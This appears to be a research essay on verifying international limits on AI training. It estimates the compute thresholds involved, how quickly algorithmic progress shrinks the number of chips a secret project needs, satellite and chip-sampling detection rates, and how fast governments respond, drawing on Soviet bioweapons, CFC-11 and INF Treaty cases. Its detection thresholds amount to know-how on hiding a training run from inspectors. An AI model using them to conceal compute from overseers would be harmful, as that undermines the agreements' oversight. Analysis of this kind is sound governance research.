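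Kaplan's figure also implies that some proposed limits would still permit frontier training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the training limits in four draft agreements. Two prohibit only training runs above 10^27 operations and require a licence above 10^25, so they would allow most of the 2026 Claude models under licence. The other two set the prohibition at 10^25 and 10^24. A limit of 10^24 is low enough to stop frontier training, but about 100 H100s could exceed it in nine and a half months, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

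backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Plan A makes new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them, and backslashN suspects that this assumption will soon fail, if it hasn't already. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models rather than all of them, so the most capable ones may have used more. A secret programme also needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. For a state that wants to pass the frontier, 10,000 chips is therefore closer to a minimum than to a realistic size.

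That minimum falls every year, though estimates of the speed differ widely. An older study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given capability fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, by counting later stages of training and following only the models that reached each capability with the least computing power. The table applies each rate to a project that needs 10,000 chips today.

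| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 1,700 | 280 |
| 16-fold | 630 | 39 |
| 60-fold | 170 | 3 |

Nobody should take the last figure literally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new algorithms are valuable only in large training runs and help little, or even hurt, in small ones. A small project would therefore benefit less than the trend suggests. The highest rates may also include gains from copying stronger models, which a violator could no longer do once it had passed everyone else. The minimum would also fall more slowly if an agreement restricted research on algorithms as well as training. But even the slowest rate cuts the minimum by nearly 90% in two years, so a limit written as a fixed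 number of operations would soon be out of date.

AI systems that do AI research could raise the gain further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. If a follower doubled the speed of its own research in the same way and nothing else changed, by Gan's simple formula it would need about 8 months to catch a halted leader instead of 12.

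Automated AI researchers run on chips, however, so a state with fewer chips can run fewer of them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China, and argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. On that view, the leader could gain more from a hidden programme than the follower could, although in Gan's main case the follower is the likely cheat.

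### How likely others are to find it

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have used open sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They have matched only 15% to specific buildings, though that search covered only large sites they could confirm publicly. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total, compared with the 1.5% that Plan A's planners expect to miss.

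Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every site above that size and missed all four below it, but four sites are too few to support a precise detection rate. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. An earlier estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A 1% false-alarm rate across all the sites above 0.1 megawatts would give inspectors 100 to 300 innocent sites to investigate.

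Records of electricity use have the same weakness. A power company would notice a load of 10 megawatts, but factories and cryptocurrency mines can have similar loads, and the company has to cooperate for the records to be available.

These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. About 10,000 H100s could also match a 2026 frontier training run in under a year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a project will soon be able to match that run at a site small enough that satellites usually fail to detect it.

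*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends following chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that nuclear inspectors made a similar choice, concentrating on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium because a state can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory. Chips could play the same part in an AI agreement, but the number needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

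Whistleblower programmes and interviews may reveal what satellites miss, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 0.5% chance per year of telling an outsider. A project with 200 staff then has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 staff has a 10% chance. The 0.5% figure is invented, and the Soviet case below suggests a far lower one for a closed state. Automation would also make exposure less likely, because fewer people would know about the project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

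Inspectors can do much better at sites a state has declared. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a forbidden training run from resident inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could also check a building against its declared design to look for concealed rooms.

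Aarne and Petrie give one of the few worked examples of a detection rate. If inspectors thoroughly test one in every 1,000 new chips, they have a 63% chance of sampling at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 altered ones. The chance falls to about 10% for a batch of 100. In the running example, a 32% chance of detection deters a violator. At this sampling rate, a batch of about 380 altered chips gives that chance if the tests always recognise an altered chip.

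Auditing how companies use their chips is less exact. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all workloads and publish how much computing power goes to research on new capabilities. They argue that the basic version couldn't verify a slowdown, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

A 6% error grows in absolute size because it applies to a total that keeps growing. The table uses Gan's equations to show how long a secret project that used all its chips for research would need to match the first year of a full-speed programme.

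| Computing power available to the secret project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5% of the country's chips, with no new ones | About 8 years |
| 5% of the country's chips, with no new ones | About 4.6 years |
| 6% of a total that doubles every six months | About 2 years |

If new chips can't escape the controls, inaccurate audits at known sites could help a violator more than a hidden stock of similar size. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visits at once but that most other methods need years of development. An agreement signed soon would have to start with the cruder methods.

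### How quickly governments could respond

A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Published work on AI verification deals mostly with the first. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to others.

Governments can stop AI activity very quickly. *Perez on the Law of Stop* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 US officials told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its leading AI models within 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't work out that quickly which users were foreign, so it shut off both for everyone. But in most of the game-theoretic models, the threat is to restart a paused programme. That could take much longer, and a government would first have to decide that the evidence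 justified it. Past treaties are the best guide to how long such decisions take.

### Three past violations

Each of these cases began with a limit that most parties kept while one party, or firms inside its territory, secretly broke it.

| | Soviet biological weapons | CFC-11 from eastern China | Russia's 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Convention of 1972, in force from 1975 | Montreal Protocol's production ban, complete by 2010 | INF Treaty of 1987 |
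| Violator's gain | A large secret arsenal | Cheaper insulating foam | Ground-launched missiles able to reach much of Europe |
| Years hidden | About 14 | About 5 | About 5 |
| How others found it | A defector | Air samples | American intelligence |
| What the compliers did | Protested, then negotiated visits | Pressed China, which closed illegal plants | Protested, imposed sanctions, then left the treaty |
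| Input it informs most | Whether a response is credible | Chance of detection | Speed of response |

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and a complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

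In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described its scale. American and British leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Western experts later visited some civilian sites but never the main military ones.

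Neither the United States nor Britain resumed making biological weapons. The United States had given them up in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. In the models' terms, it preferred S to R, so the Soviet Union had no race to fear. The military gain is hard to judge, since the Soviet Union never used the arsenal in a war. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, recalled that Soviet officials didn't believe the Americans had really stopped. The Soviet Union may therefore have cheated partly out of mistrust, as in a stag hunt, and not only out of temptation.

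The case also gives little reason to rely on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked in the programme for 15 years, there was one decisive disclosure in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret project with 200 staff would have about a 0.04% chance of exposure each year, compared with 63% in the example above. Most of the Soviet staff knew only a small part of the programme and couldn't travel freely, so this rate is probably too low for AI researchers with international careers.

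**CFC-11** damages the ozone layer, and countries had agreed to end its production by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. Researchers then traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, with help from stations in South Korea and Japan. By then, undercover investigators had found Chinese foam makers using the gas because it cost less than the legal substitutes.

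By 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level. The response worked quickly because the violators were private firms and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them. A government running its own secret AI project wouldn't cooperate as readily. Still, the case is a fair guide to what might happen if a company broke an AI agreement without its government's knowledge.

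Detection worked because the gas spreads around the world and lasts for decades, so the violators could not contain the evidence at their sites. Even so, it took about five years to notice the increase and another year to find where a large part of it came from. An AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, and its heat and power use are detectable only near the site.

**The 9M729 missile.** The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American officials, Russia began flight tests of the 9M729 in 2008. The United States raised the issue privately with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied violating the treaty, said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaching the treaty with its missile-defence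 launchers.

The United States placed trade restrictions on two Russian companies in December 2017 and began research on a missile of its own. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019, six years after first raising the issue, by which time Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. It could do this so quickly because it had prepared. The decision to leave was slow partly because the United States already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so it gave up relatively little by staying in the treaty. It also wanted its NATO allies to agree that Russia was at fault.

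The three violations stayed hidden for an average of about eight years. If inspectors found AI violations at that rate, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one within 12 months, compared with the 32% needed in the running example. An AI agreement would probably have far more monitoring than these treaties did, so 12% is a reasonable low estimate rather than a forecast.

Inspectors alone don't guarantee a better result. Iraq had accepted nuclear inspections, but they largely missed its secret programme, whose extent became clear only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Allison and Herzog note that this discovery led to broader inspection powers, and that detection methods have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. An AI agreement might not survive its first crisis long enough for its detection methods to improve.

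### The violations missing from the record

Historians can study only the violations that somebody discovered. If Vladimir Pasechnik had not defected, the Soviet biological weapons programme might have remained unproven for much longer, even though others suspected that the official explanation for the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, contaminated meat, was false.

This makes detection look both more common and faster than it is. Suppose violations begin at a steady rate during a 20-year agreement, and each has a constant chance of discovery and would stay hidden for 20 years on average. By the end of the agreement, investigators would have found only 37% of the violations. Those would have stayed hidden for an average of 5.6 years, because the slower discoveries would not have happened yet. A researcher who looked only at the known cases would conclude that detection was more than three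 times as fast as it was.

Allison and Herzog write that inspectors and intelligence agencies kept the odds of undetected nuclear proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. They may be right, since a nuclear programme needs large facilities and the weapons are hard to keep secret for ever. But a state that successfully hid a programme would not appear in the evidence for this claim.

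The three cases also can't show how often states cheat, because the table includes only cases of cheating and omits the many parties that kept these agreements.

### Which uncertainty changes the verdict

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that compliance is the better choice. The detection threshold quantifies that aim. With C fixed at 2.5, a party complies if the probability of detection, q, is at least (T − 2.5)/(T − R), where R is its payoff if it is caught cheating.

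The evidence on algorithms affects T. In the running example, a secret project costs 0.8 and a pause costs 0.2. If the project fails unnoticed and causes no harm, the violator gets 1.9, so cheating is worth considering only if the chance of success is at least 46%. If better algorithms cut the project's cost to 0.2, the same as the pause, success is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 = 3.8 and failure is worth 2.5. Cheating is then tempting at any chance of success.

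The historical cases suggest a range for R. After the anthrax outbreak, the Soviet Union faced protests but kept its programme, so its payoff stayed at T. China closed the plants that made CFC-11, and the agreement continued. The United States eventually answered the Russian missile by racing, which is the response used in most of the models. The table also includes a harsher response, in which sanctions lower the violator's payoff by another 1.0 beyond the effect of the race.

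| Secret project | T | Race plus sanctions | Race | Project closed, agreement continues | Protest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, 8% chance of success | 2.6 | 4% | 6% | 100% | Never deterred |
| Running example | 3.2 | 22% | 32% | 54% | Never deterred |
| Cheap, certain to succeed unless caught | 3.8 | 34% | 46% | 100% | Never deterred |
| Sole control worth 6 instead of 4 | 4.8 | 48% | 61% | 79% | Never deterred |

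With the 12% chance of detection from the historical cases, only a race deters anyone, and it deters only the unpromising project in the top row. Inspectors who found a project after 12 months on average would have a 63% chance of finding it within a 12-month window. At that level, a race deters every project in the table, so the uncertainty about T no longer matters. The choice of response still matters, because closing the project deters only the violator in the running example and protest deters nobody.

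A violator that has to close a cheap project loses almost nothing and can try again, so the injured state would have to impose some further loss.

Good inspections can also lose their value if governments are slow to act on the findings. The next table varies only the time governments take to act, with the same inspectors and the same 12-month window.

| Time from discovery to effective response | Chance of responding in time |
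|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 2 months | 57% |
| 6 months | 39% |
| 9 months | 22% |
| 12 months | 0% |

In the running example, deterrence fails if the response takes longer than about 7.4 months. The United States took six years to respond to the Russian missile. A government could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a restart and by keeping its research teams together. Neither step requires new inspection technology. The maximum response time also gets shorter as a pause goes on. By month 24 of the pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, when the window has shrunk to 5.7 months, governments with the same inspectors would have to respond within about five weeks to deter a violator.
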